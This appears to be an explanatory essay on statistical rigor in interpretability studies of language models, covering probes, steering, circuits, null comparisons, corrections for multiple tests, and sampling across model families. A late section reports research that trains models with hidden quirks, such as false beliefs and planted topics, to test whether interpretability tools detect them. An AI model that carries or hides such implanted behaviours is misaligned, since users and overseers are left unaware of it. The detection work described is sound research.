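# Standards for Reporting Interpretability Results Across Many Models

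## What an interpretability study across many models measures

Interpretability research examines what happens inside a neural network. A typical study of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, locates some property in the model's internal computation, such as whether a text is hostile or whether the model is about to refuse a request. It then tests whether a change at that spot changes the output. The vast majority of this work has covered just three broad kinds of network, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that calls it a somewhat open question how far the findings carry over to others. Larger comparisons have since appeared, some with dozens of models. The result of such a comparison is usually a single figure, and working out what it measures takes some care.

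### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers, and Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B has 26. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

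Each layer adds its result to a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token's numbers and the output of every layer so far. In symbols, the stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + block(h(ℓ−1)),

where "block" stands for whatever layer ℓ computes. In Gemma-2-2B, h is a list of 2,304 numbers for each token. Since every layer works on the same running total, a researcher can measure or alter it after any of them, so a model with 26 layers offers 26 places to look. To compare models of different depth, researchers use relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers: layer 13 of 26 and layer 16 of 32 both sit at 0.5.

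### Probes, steering vectors, autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs a few hundred film reviews through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, and fits a linear rule that separates the positive reviews from the negative. High accuracy on new reviews shows that the layer carries information about sentiment, but not whether the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues advise treating a probe's result as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

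A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method, difference of means, subtracts the average activation over prompts that lack some property from the average over prompts that have it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered prompts whose answer is London towards "Paris". Adding the vector at a late layer changed the completions in both Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Adding it at the middle layer, the usual default, had no effect on either model.

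A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one wide hidden layer. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should match, but label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. Sharkey and colleagues cite a single feature that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the test set's official labels. They also cite autoencoders that had a good feature for refusing harmful requests when trained on chat text, but not when trained on general text. The features an autoencoder finds therefore depend partly on its own training data.

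A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out some behaviour. In the standard example, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small transformers, attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in different layers combine to continue repeated text. If "Barack Obama" has appeared once and "Barack" appears again, they raise the probability of "Obama". Researchers look for circuits by ablation, removing or replacing a component and measuring what changes. For example, they might record activations on "the capital of Italy is", insert them one component at a time into a run on "the capital of France is", and note which components shift the answer from Paris to Rome.

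Researchers usually build such tools for one model at a time, as *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) points out before testing whether a tool can be transferred from one model to another. A study of many models therefore normally repeats the whole procedure for each model. A trial is a test of one model on one concept under one fixed protocol.

### Concepts, families, architectures and seeds

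A concept is a property, such as sentiment or refusal, that researchers try to find or change inside a model. In practice, they define it with a set of example texts. Billa's study uses two groups of about 22 prompts for each controlled concept, and another researcher's prompts for the same concept could give a different score.

An architecture is the design of a network, as distinct from its trained weights. It covers the network's depth and width, the type of attention it uses, and whether it is a transformer. Billa includes two networks that are not transformers, Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B. A model family is a narrower group of models from one developer that share a design and usually training data. For example, the ten Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same collection of English documents. One company can have several families. Meta's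 Llama 2 and Llama 3, for instance, generally count as separate families.

A seed is the number that fixes a random process, and the word means little unless a study specifies which process. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) trained Pythia nine more times at each of five sizes, and the seed set the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. In other studies, "five seeds" may mean training a probe five times on one unchanged model, or drawing the test prompts five times, both of which take far less compute. A refit is a model or tool trained again by the same recipe with a new seed.

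Two models from the same family are not independent observations, because a quirk of their shared data or design that helped a method work on one is likely to be present in the other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took pairs of models that had both missed a multiple-choice question and checked how often they picked the same wrong answer. Across 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% if the models had picked at random. In a regression that accounted for the models' accuracy, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same developer and a further 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture. These results compare models' answers, so they are only indirect evidence about probes and steering vectors. Family labels also miss some dependences. On a second dataset, a Google model and one from the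 company Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

Treating related models as independent makes results look more precise than they are. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of language models' knowledge across many languages, gives each model family its own baseline and its own response to model size in the regression, because the confidence intervals would otherwise be too narrow. Trials also depend on one another in other ways, such as through shared concepts, and this matters a good deal when researchers count wins.

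### A small invented study

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of building steering vectors works better than the usual one. The usual method, difference of means, is the baseline they compare the new method against. The new method uses the direction of a trained probe. They test both methods on three models and four concepts (positive sentiment, refusal, past tense and truthfulness). Alder-2B (24 layers) and Alder-8B (32 layers) belong to one family, and Birch-7B (28 layers) comes from another developer. At every layer of every model, the team adds one vector at a time, collects 100 replies to test prompts, and counts how many more replies show the concept than without steering.

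The three models have 84 layers in total, so four concepts and two methods give 84 × 4 × 2 = 672 scores, from 67,200 replies. Each pairing of a model with a concept is a trial, so there are 12. Few readers want all 672 scores, so the team keeps one layer per trial and method, which leaves 24 scores, and compares the two methods within each trial. If the new method scores better than the baseline in seven trials and worse in five, its win rate (the share of trials in which it scores better) is 7/12, or 58%. The team would count any ties separately.

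Published studies follow the same pattern on a larger scale, with many runs on fewer models from still fewer families. Armstrong and colleagues report more than 16,000 runs over 110 model pairs from five families.

On the way from the replies to the 58% the team made at least six choices, and each had a respectable alternative.

| Choice | What the team did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
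| Models | Two Alders and a Birch | Three models from three developers |
| Concepts | Four familiar ones | Four drawn at random from a long list |
| Layer | The best-scoring layer for each trial and method | The middle layer of every model |
| Method | Baseline at its published settings | Baseline tuned as hard as the new method |
| Metric | Replies that show the concept | Replies that show it and are still fluent |
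| Trials to drop | None | Those with few usable test prompts |

Such choices can matter more than the method under test. Billa tested whether a quick measurement predicts which concepts a researcher can steer. The rank correlation was 0.18, no better than chance, across five loosely matched concepts, but between 0.86 and 0.91 across a controlled set in which each concept had two possible answers and the prompt format was consistent. Billa has good reason to prefer the controlled set, because the original five concepts differed in their number of answers and wording as well as in how steerable they were. Still, readers who saw only one of these results would judge the method very differently depending on which one it was.

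Scoring errors can also change the measured size of an effect. DoLa is meant to make a model more truthful by contrasting the word probabilities at its last layer with those at an earlier one. In the original report, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.64 on one measure of truthfulness with DoLa and 0.41 without it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that the 0.64 was calculated from values that were not proper probabilities. The corrected score was 0.52, so DoLa still improved the score, but by about half as much as reported.

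### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when a study reports results that were chosen because they looked good. Suppose the team sees the 58% and then notices that two of the Birch trials, both of which the new method lost, had few usable test prompts. Without those trials the new method wins seven of ten, or 70%, though no model's replies have changed. If the team had set a minimum number of prompts beforehand and these two trials had fallen short of it, the 70% would be a fair count over a smaller set. Billa, for example, leaves blank any result with fewer than ten prompts to steer towards, a rule based on sample size and not on which method won.

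Choosing the best layer creates more room for selection bias, because the highest of 32 noisy scores will usually overstate how well that layer does on fresh prompts. The standard protection is to pick the layer on one set of examples and report the score on a held-out set that the team didn't use to fit the vector or choose any setting.

The team can handle the remaining choices in two broad ways. It can preregister the analysis plan, fixing and dating it before seeing any results, or it can do a multiverse analysis, running every defensible combination of settings and reporting the spread of conclusions. Even with the models, concepts and methods settled, three rules for picking a layer, two metrics and two rules for dropping trials would make twelve analyses of the same replies.

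### One model, one family, or language models in general

The 58% also doesn't show which models the wins came from. If the new method won on three of the four concepts in each Alder model and on one of the four in Birch, the team could make three different claims.

The narrowest claim is that the new method beats the baseline on most of these concepts in Alder-8B. Testing more models would not help support it. The claim could fail if the result depends on the particular test prompts, the texts that define each concept, or the seed used to train the probe, all of which the team can check within that one model.

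The team's evidence that the method works better in the Alder family is six wins in eight trials, but those trials cover only two models, which were built in mostly the same way. Testing other sizes of Alder would help, and so would testing retrained copies of these two models, if anyone can afford to train them.

For a claim about language models in general, the relevant sample size is two families, and their results disagree. The win rate also depends partly on which models the study included. With two Birches and one Alder, and the same record in each family, the new method would have won five of twelve trials, or 42%, and the baseline would have looked better.

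DoLa's original report covered only the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues later tested the method on ten models from seven families. On the strictest truthfulness score, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 from 0.26 to 0.32, a somewhat smaller gain than originally reported, and Pythia from 0.23 to 0.26. It left Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo unchanged and lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 from 0.39 to 0.37. DoLa therefore failed to generalise, even with the settings that scored best on each model.

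Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed for claims of these different scopes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every finding as a statistical estimate that needs a stated uncertainty and a comparison with a null. A null is a case known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. Da Silva and colleagues argue that most results rest on too few models, and that a claim about language models needs a proper sample of them. A third view is that close study of one model can be enough, much as biologists have learned a great deal from the fruit fly. Sharkey and colleagues develop this comparison and discuss its risks.

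## The view that interpretability findings are statistical estimates

Researchers identify a circuit or measure a probe's accuracy using a limited set of prompts, and other prompts might have given a different result. The finding is therefore an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and researchers should state what quantity it estimates and how far off it could be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) makes the fullest case for this view.

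### A dead fish and a random network

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels, small cubes of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. With no real difference to find, each voxel would have a 0.1% chance of passing that threshold, so about eight would pass on average. False positives also tend to clump because neighbouring voxels share noise. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at the much looser threshold of 0.25.

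Every major software package for brain imaging already included such corrections, but in the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant articles published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one. *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, points out that the salmon study's message was only that researchers should correct for the number of tests, although people often cite it as proof that brain scanning is unreliable.

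The equivalent experiment in *Dead Salmons* uses BERT, an older Google language model, with all its weights set at random, so it has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

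The analogy with the salmon is imperfect. The salmon's apparent brain activity was noise, and correcting for the number of tests removed it. The probe on random BERT picks up a real signal. A word like "awful" enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble that list without erasing it, so the probe can recover sentiment from a network that has learned nothing about sentiment. No correction for the number of tests would fix this, because the mistake is comparing the probe with random guessing. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers.

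### Comparing a result with a null

The remedy is to compare the trained model with a null that keeps most of the set-up but destroys whatever the claim is about. Suppose the team from the invented study trains a sentiment probe on layer 14 of Birch-7B and gets 86% accuracy on held-out reviews. It builds B null models, repeats the whole procedure on each, and counts how many reach 86%. The estimated p-value is

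p = (1 + number of nulls that reach the real score) / (B + 1).

The added 1s count the real model as one of the candidates. If the real model were a draw from the null, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With B = 20 it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 nulls are enough for a test at the 0.05 level. The false-positive rate stays within the stated level for any B, but a small B makes the test less sensitive. With 20 nulls, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, if one null reaches 86%. With 100 nulls, the smallest p-value is 0.0099, and the result stays significant if up to four nulls reach the real score.

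The choice of null determines what the test can rule out.

| Null | What it destroys | What it keeps | What the team can rule out if the real model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the model learned | The architecture and the inputs | That the design and the words in the prompt are enough |
| Reinitialised blocks | What the chosen layers learned | The rest of the network, such as its word embeddings | That the rest of the network already supplied the result |
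| Random rotation of the activations | Which coordinates hold which information | Distances and angles between activations | That any other set of axes would do as well |
| Shuffled labels | The link between text and label | The trained network | That the probe is flexible enough to fit anything |

A badly matched null can make a finding look better supported than it is. Random BERT would pass a shuffled-label test because sentiment can be recovered from its activations, so a paper with only that control has not ruled out getting the same result from an untrained network. Rotation is not a useful control for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction just as easily, but it suits claims about individual neurons. The computation required is rarely a good reason to leave nulls out, since none of these four requires retraining the language model and several need at most one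 pass through the network.

The paper reports three tests with 100 nulls each. In the first, on 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random BERTs. The gap between trained and random models widened in the later layers. In the second, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the null. The third used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Its nulls kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Such a slight gain can be 25 standard deviations because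 the nulls differ so little from one another, so a study should report the size of the gain as well as its significance.

The first result leaves open whether BERT has learned anything about sentiment. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives the random layers. Comparison with the null measures how much training added to that information. A task whose answer can't be determined from the individual words would test the method better.

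### Testing many layers and features

Running too many tests, the problem the dead salmon study illustrated, is also common in interpretability. If a team tests 1,000 features in each of 26 layers for a link to a concept at the 0.05 level, it should expect about 1,300 false positives if none of the features is related to the concept.

Corrections for multiple tests commonly use one of two standards. The stricter one limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false positive among all the tests. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The other standard limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results a study reports. It suits a search in which a few wrong features on a long list do little harm. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and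 Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × q/m, where m is the number of tests and q is the target rate. It then accepts every result up to that rank.

Suppose the team tests five features in layer 14 of Birch-7B and five in layer 20 for an association with positive sentiment, with q = 0.05.

| Rank | Feature | p-value | Threshold | Below it? |
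|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20-D | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 14-A | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 20-B | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 14-C | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 20-A | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 14-E | 0.034 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 20-E | 0.043 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 14-B | 0.210 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 20-C | 0.480 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 14-D | 0.830 | 0.050 | No |

The last p-value below its threshold is at rank 5, so the team accepts the first five features, including 20-B, which missed its own threshold. The team would have accepted seven features without correction and only two with Bonferroni, which requires a p-value of 0.005 or lower for each feature.

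This changes how many nulls the team needs. With 20 nulls per feature, no p-value can be lower than 0.048, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would accept either all ten features or none. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 nulls. If the team only wants to make a claim about its best feature, it can run all ten tests on each null, keep the highest score from each, and compare its own highest score with those. That is a single test, so 20 nulls are enough again.

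The correction only works if m counts every test the team ran, including those on layers left out of the paper. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* asks authors to state how many tests they ran and how they corrected for them, and to label results as corrected or uncorrected. Interpretability papers could adopt this rule unchanged. The correction does not fix the inflated effect size at the best-scoring layer.

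### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

Features in a sparse autoencoder often overlap, so one that merely tends to be active alongside a sentiment feature will also correlate with sentiment. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) handles this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature a synthetic double. Each double correlates with the other features as the original does, but Enkhbayar generated it without using the sentiment labels. He ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through Pythia-70M and took the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an autoencoder trained on one layer.

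A single regression then predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns. Feature j gets the score

W(j) = |weight on the feature| − |weight on its double|.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below −t is therefore a fair guess at how many of the scores above t are flukes. Enkhbayar chose the smallest t for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ 0.10.

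This gave t = 0.158, and 129 features passed. By the formula, no more than 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry sentiment information and 75% do not. The second claim doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail when the sample is too small to detect it or when another feature already supplies the same information. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but the method treats such scores as chance. The 10% is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so it does not guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 features are false. That average also depends on modelling the features' distribution well, and the study used a bell-curve approximation for activations that are typically never negative and often exactly zero.

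Knockoffs handle many overlapping features clearly better than picking the ones that look interpretable. They would not have exposed the problem with random BERT, because they test whether a feature is associated with the labels, and some features in a random network are. To claim that the model learned these features, researchers also need a random-weights null. The evidence so far comes from one layer of one small model, with one seed.

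### How much a circuit changes when the prompts change

A finding can beat every null and still be imprecise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how imprecise circuits are. The three also wrote *Dead Salmons* with a fourth co-author, so the argument and much of the evidence for it come from the same group.

The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: working out who received something in a short story, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a date range with a later year. A connection between two components is called an edge. To score an edge, a researcher replaces its value with the one from an altered prompt, as in the Paris and Rome example, and records how much the output changes. The edge's importance is the average change over many prompts, and a selection rule determines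 which edges make up the circuit.

Calculating these scores exactly takes a lot of compute, and the researchers did it only for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a popular shortcut that estimates the scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see what this does to the circuit, they resampled the prompts 100 times, each time drawing a new set from the original one, with repeats allowed, and running the whole search again. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

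| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 25 edges each have an overlap of 0.56 if they share 18 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples, and the average in their own study is well below that. Two 25-edge circuits would need to share at least 23 edges to exceed 0.8.

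The reason the circuits change so much is less clear. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts estimates an edge's importance fairly precisely, to within about 5%. Much of the instability may therefore come from edges close to the cut-off, which enter the circuit with one sample and drop out with the next. The researchers accept this as a possible explanation and add that their index counts all edges equally, so it could hide a stable core. It is also unclear why resampled prompts should give less stable circuits than newly generated ones, which also have sampling noise. The paraphrase figures exclude the verb task, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

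The practical recommendation to resample still holds, because resampling lets readers tell which edges of a circuit would remain with another set of prompts. They can't tell this from a diagram based on a single set. The group also found large changes when they varied the analysis settings, which are a separate source of uncertainty. Retraining the model with a new seed is another.

### Failures that more data cannot cure

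*Dead Salmons* sorts the ways a finding can go wrong into four kinds. It starts from a definition of what makes an explanation good. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, such as what it outputs on certain prompts or after certain ablations. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's actual answer to q, the answer e predicts),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L among those the researcher is willing to consider.

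Estimation error is the gap between the explanation a study finds and the one it would have found with unlimited data. It is the only one of the four kinds of error that adding prompts reliably reduces.

Misspecification means that none of the explanations under consideration fits the model well. If a researcher looks only for linear directions and the model stores a concept in some other form, the best direction will still predict badly after a million prompts. Misspecification shows up as error that stays high however much data the study uses, so researchers should report the error of the explanation they choose.

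A mismatch between quantity and claim occurs when a researcher measures one thing correctly but asserts another. For example, researchers often infer from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the probed information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Position* about causal interpretations that go further than the evidence. More data can make this problem worse. With 30,000 sentences instead of 300, the probe on random BERT would have beaten chance more convincingly, but the claim that BERT had learned sentiment would have been just as false.

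The paper considers the fourth kind, non-identifiability, the most fundamental. It means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well and can't be told apart even with unlimited data of the same sort. In the paper's small example, a network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, which both copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so it always equals X. A researcher tests each possible circuit in the usual way, by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all pass, and testing more inputs wouldn't change that. Preferring small circuits doesn't solve the problem, because it rules out the circuit with both components, which is the only complete description of the network, and gives no reason to choose between the other two, since A and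 B are interchangeable.

A different experiment settles the question. When the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only B predicts 0, because A lies outside it. That circuit is therefore wrong, and the same intervention on B rules out the circuit containing only A. Such interventions are easy to find in a toy network. Large networks also have redundant components, some of which take over when a researcher ablates another, but nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

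### What a study should report

The paper turns these ideas into a reporting workflow. Applied to the probe on Birch-7B, it would go roughly as follows. The team states that it is explaining how film reviews, and only film reviews, affect the activations at layer 14. It also states that it considered only linear probes and scored them by held-out accuracy. It reports the error of the best probe and whether other directions predict sentiment equally well, describing the set if they do. It gives an interval from resampling the reviews and compares the score with a random-weights null. It labels the result descriptive so readers don't take it as evidence that the model uses the direction. Authors don't have to use the formal notation, but they should be able to say what they chose. The workflow does not cover exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

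The view also depends a good deal on researchers' honesty. A team can still choose questions and candidate explanations that favour its preferred answer, as long as it discloses the choice. Readers can then see, for instance, that the chosen explanation was compared with only two others.

### Objections

Some researchers think that better methods will solve these problems without a general theory of statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's flexibility and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. That is fair, but it also concedes that better methods remove some of the error. Exact edge scores, for example, varied much less relative to their mean than the shortcut's scores did. The objection fails for the network with two copies of X, where the answer is ambiguous even though every measurement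 is exact.

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not current evidence can identify it. The paper's strongest reply is that a realist can accept the whole framework, because anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. In the toy example, it takes an intervention or a full reading of the wiring to know that B matters, so a realist can't dismiss the circuit containing only A just because anyone can see that B is there. Researchers lack a full reading of the wiring in a model with billions of weights.

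Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task. The paper largely agrees, but replies that a test of usefulness can still produce dead salmons if it has no null and no measure of uncertainty. This is right, but it doesn't explain why a pragmatist should care about non-identifiability. If a steering vector reliably makes a model more polite, it may not matter that ten other vectors would do the same. The toy network gives a better answer. The circuit with only A always predicts the output correctly, but removing A doesn't switch the behaviour off, because B still copies the input. So whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for, and it matters most to people who want to remove a behaviour from a model.

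Another limit, which none of these objections addresses, is that every null, interval and p-value described here concerns a single trained network. Comparison with a hundred random BERTs can show that trained BERT has learned something, but it provides no evidence about Llama or Qwen. To generalize across models, the paper proposes meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies, but a pooled result can only be as general as the set of models those studies included.

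## The view that claims about language models need a sample of models

Some researchers treat a general claim about language models as a claim about a population of models, which needs a sample of models much as a claim about voters needs a sample of voters. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines each member of this population by its architecture, starting weights and training data. He argues that the field has no clear principles for choosing a representative sample, which makes it hard for researchers to say which population they mean or why they picked their models.

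Most studies use very few models. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Most of the findings from 2025 rest on one model and one dataset, and no finding rests on more than 19 models. In *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of interpretability research on syntax, BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, although newer work covers a wider range of models. Recent advice also focuses on single models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends an evaluation protocol that begins by specifying the model, layers and behaviour, then checks stability across seeds, settings and paraphrases. The protocol doesn't set a minimum number of models or model families.

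### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Da Silva and colleagues, who reran three steering methods on models the original studies had not covered. One was DoLa, which did not generalise beyond the first Llama family. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to capture what a model learns from worked examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, wet →", most models continue with "dry". Both methods turn a task like this into a vector, so the model can do it without seeing any examples.

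To build a function vector, a researcher averages the output of each attention head over many prompts with ten examples each, ranks the heads by how much each one helps recover the right answer, and sums the averages of the top few. The researcher then adds this vector to the residual stream at one layer. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer on a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation at the same layer on a prompt with no examples.

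Da Silva and colleagues used 11 word tasks (antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation to and from four languages) on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy under steering to its accuracy when shown five examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the steered model exceeded each fraction of its five-example accuracy.

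| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each pair. For the second row, they also tried eight head counts and eight strengths, which makes 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model, all scored on 50 word pairs. The same search makes the failures more convincing, because in 24% of the pairs no combination got the model past half of its five-example accuracy.

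The replication also cast doubt on the explanation behind function vectors, that a small number of attention heads carry the information about a task. The original study found that performance in GPT-J levelled off after about ten heads. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary size, type of attention and several other features, but found no pattern that would predict where the methods fail. They also suspected that a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text caused DoLa's failures, but OLMo behaved much the same before and after that stage. The models differed in training data and optimisation as well as design, so the comparison could not isolate any one cause. This is a good argument for sampling,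 because if researchers can't tell from a model's specifications whether a method will work on it, they have to test it.

The sample is less varied than "14 families" suggests, because the study counts Llama 1, 2, 3.1 and 3.2 as four families. The 14 families come from eight developers. The study also covers three popular methods rather than a random sample of methods, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all interpretability findings would fail in the same way.

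### The same behaviour from different training

Even two versions of one model that behave alike can give different results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an odd behaviour, or quirk, to test whether interpretability tools can find it. The three quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. The first version of the study, from July 2026, had 54 models, and the current one has 61, all built from OLMo 2 or Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters.

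The team used seven training methods. Six add the quirk after the model's ordinary training, using transcripts that show the behaviour, documents that describe it, or pairs of better and worse replies, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh mixes the reply pairs into the stage of ordinary training that already uses such pairs, where they make up less than 2.5% of the data. This is closer to how a real model might pick up an unwanted habit.

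A stronger quirk is easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until all versions showed a given quirk about equally often. For example, nearly all the OLMo models with the cake quirk gave false baking advice in 23% to 31% of their replies to baking questions. The team also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the replies of a model that has the quirk. A Gemma model always learned from an OLMo model, or the reverse.

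One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain words. The table shows how often the oracle led an investigator to the right quirk.

| How the model got the quirk | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, pairs added to the ordinary training stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
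| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained on pairs | 5.6% |

A team that tested the oracle only on quirks added afterwards would therefore rate it much higher than a team that used the more realistic method. The ranking of the training methods also changed from quirk to quirk, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated text made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on models built in many different ways and giving little weight to the result from any one of them.

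Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the team tried this only with the cake quirk. The tools mostly failed to find that quirk in any version, so scores had little room to vary. The study also used small models and harmless quirks, and matching how often a quirk appears doesn't make two models behave identically. Still, most of these differences arose between models with the same base and the same quirk, which shows that a sample of architectures can miss an important source of variation.

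### What it means for two models to share a finding

Researchers need a rule for deciding whether a finding holds in a model before they can count the models in which it does. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M are "noun phrase heads", which attach "quick" and "brown" to "fox". The head numbers can't generalise even to a retrained copy of the same model, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Trott proposes five ways in which two models could still have the same mechanism.

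| Axis | What the models share | A claim about noun phrase heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job a component does | Removing the heads damages the same ability in every model |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Its absolute or relative depth | The heads sit at a relative depth of about 0.5 |
| Relational | Its links to other components | The heads take input from heads that track the previous token |
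| Configurational | Its place in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights occupy the same region in every model |

The functional axis is the minimum, since components with different functions aren't the same mechanism wherever they are, and the other four axes add detail. Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text, are the best-supported case. They have the same function in models of various sizes, form at similar points in training, tend to be at similar relative depths, and work with a previous-token head. Trott knew of no study that had checked the configurational axis for induction heads.

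The number of models in which a study reports a finding can depend on the choice of axis. Suppose all ten models in a sample have noun phrase heads, but only four have them near the middle layer. The finding holds in ten of ten models if the axis is whether the heads exist, and in four of ten if it is where they are. Researchers should therefore specify the axis before they count.

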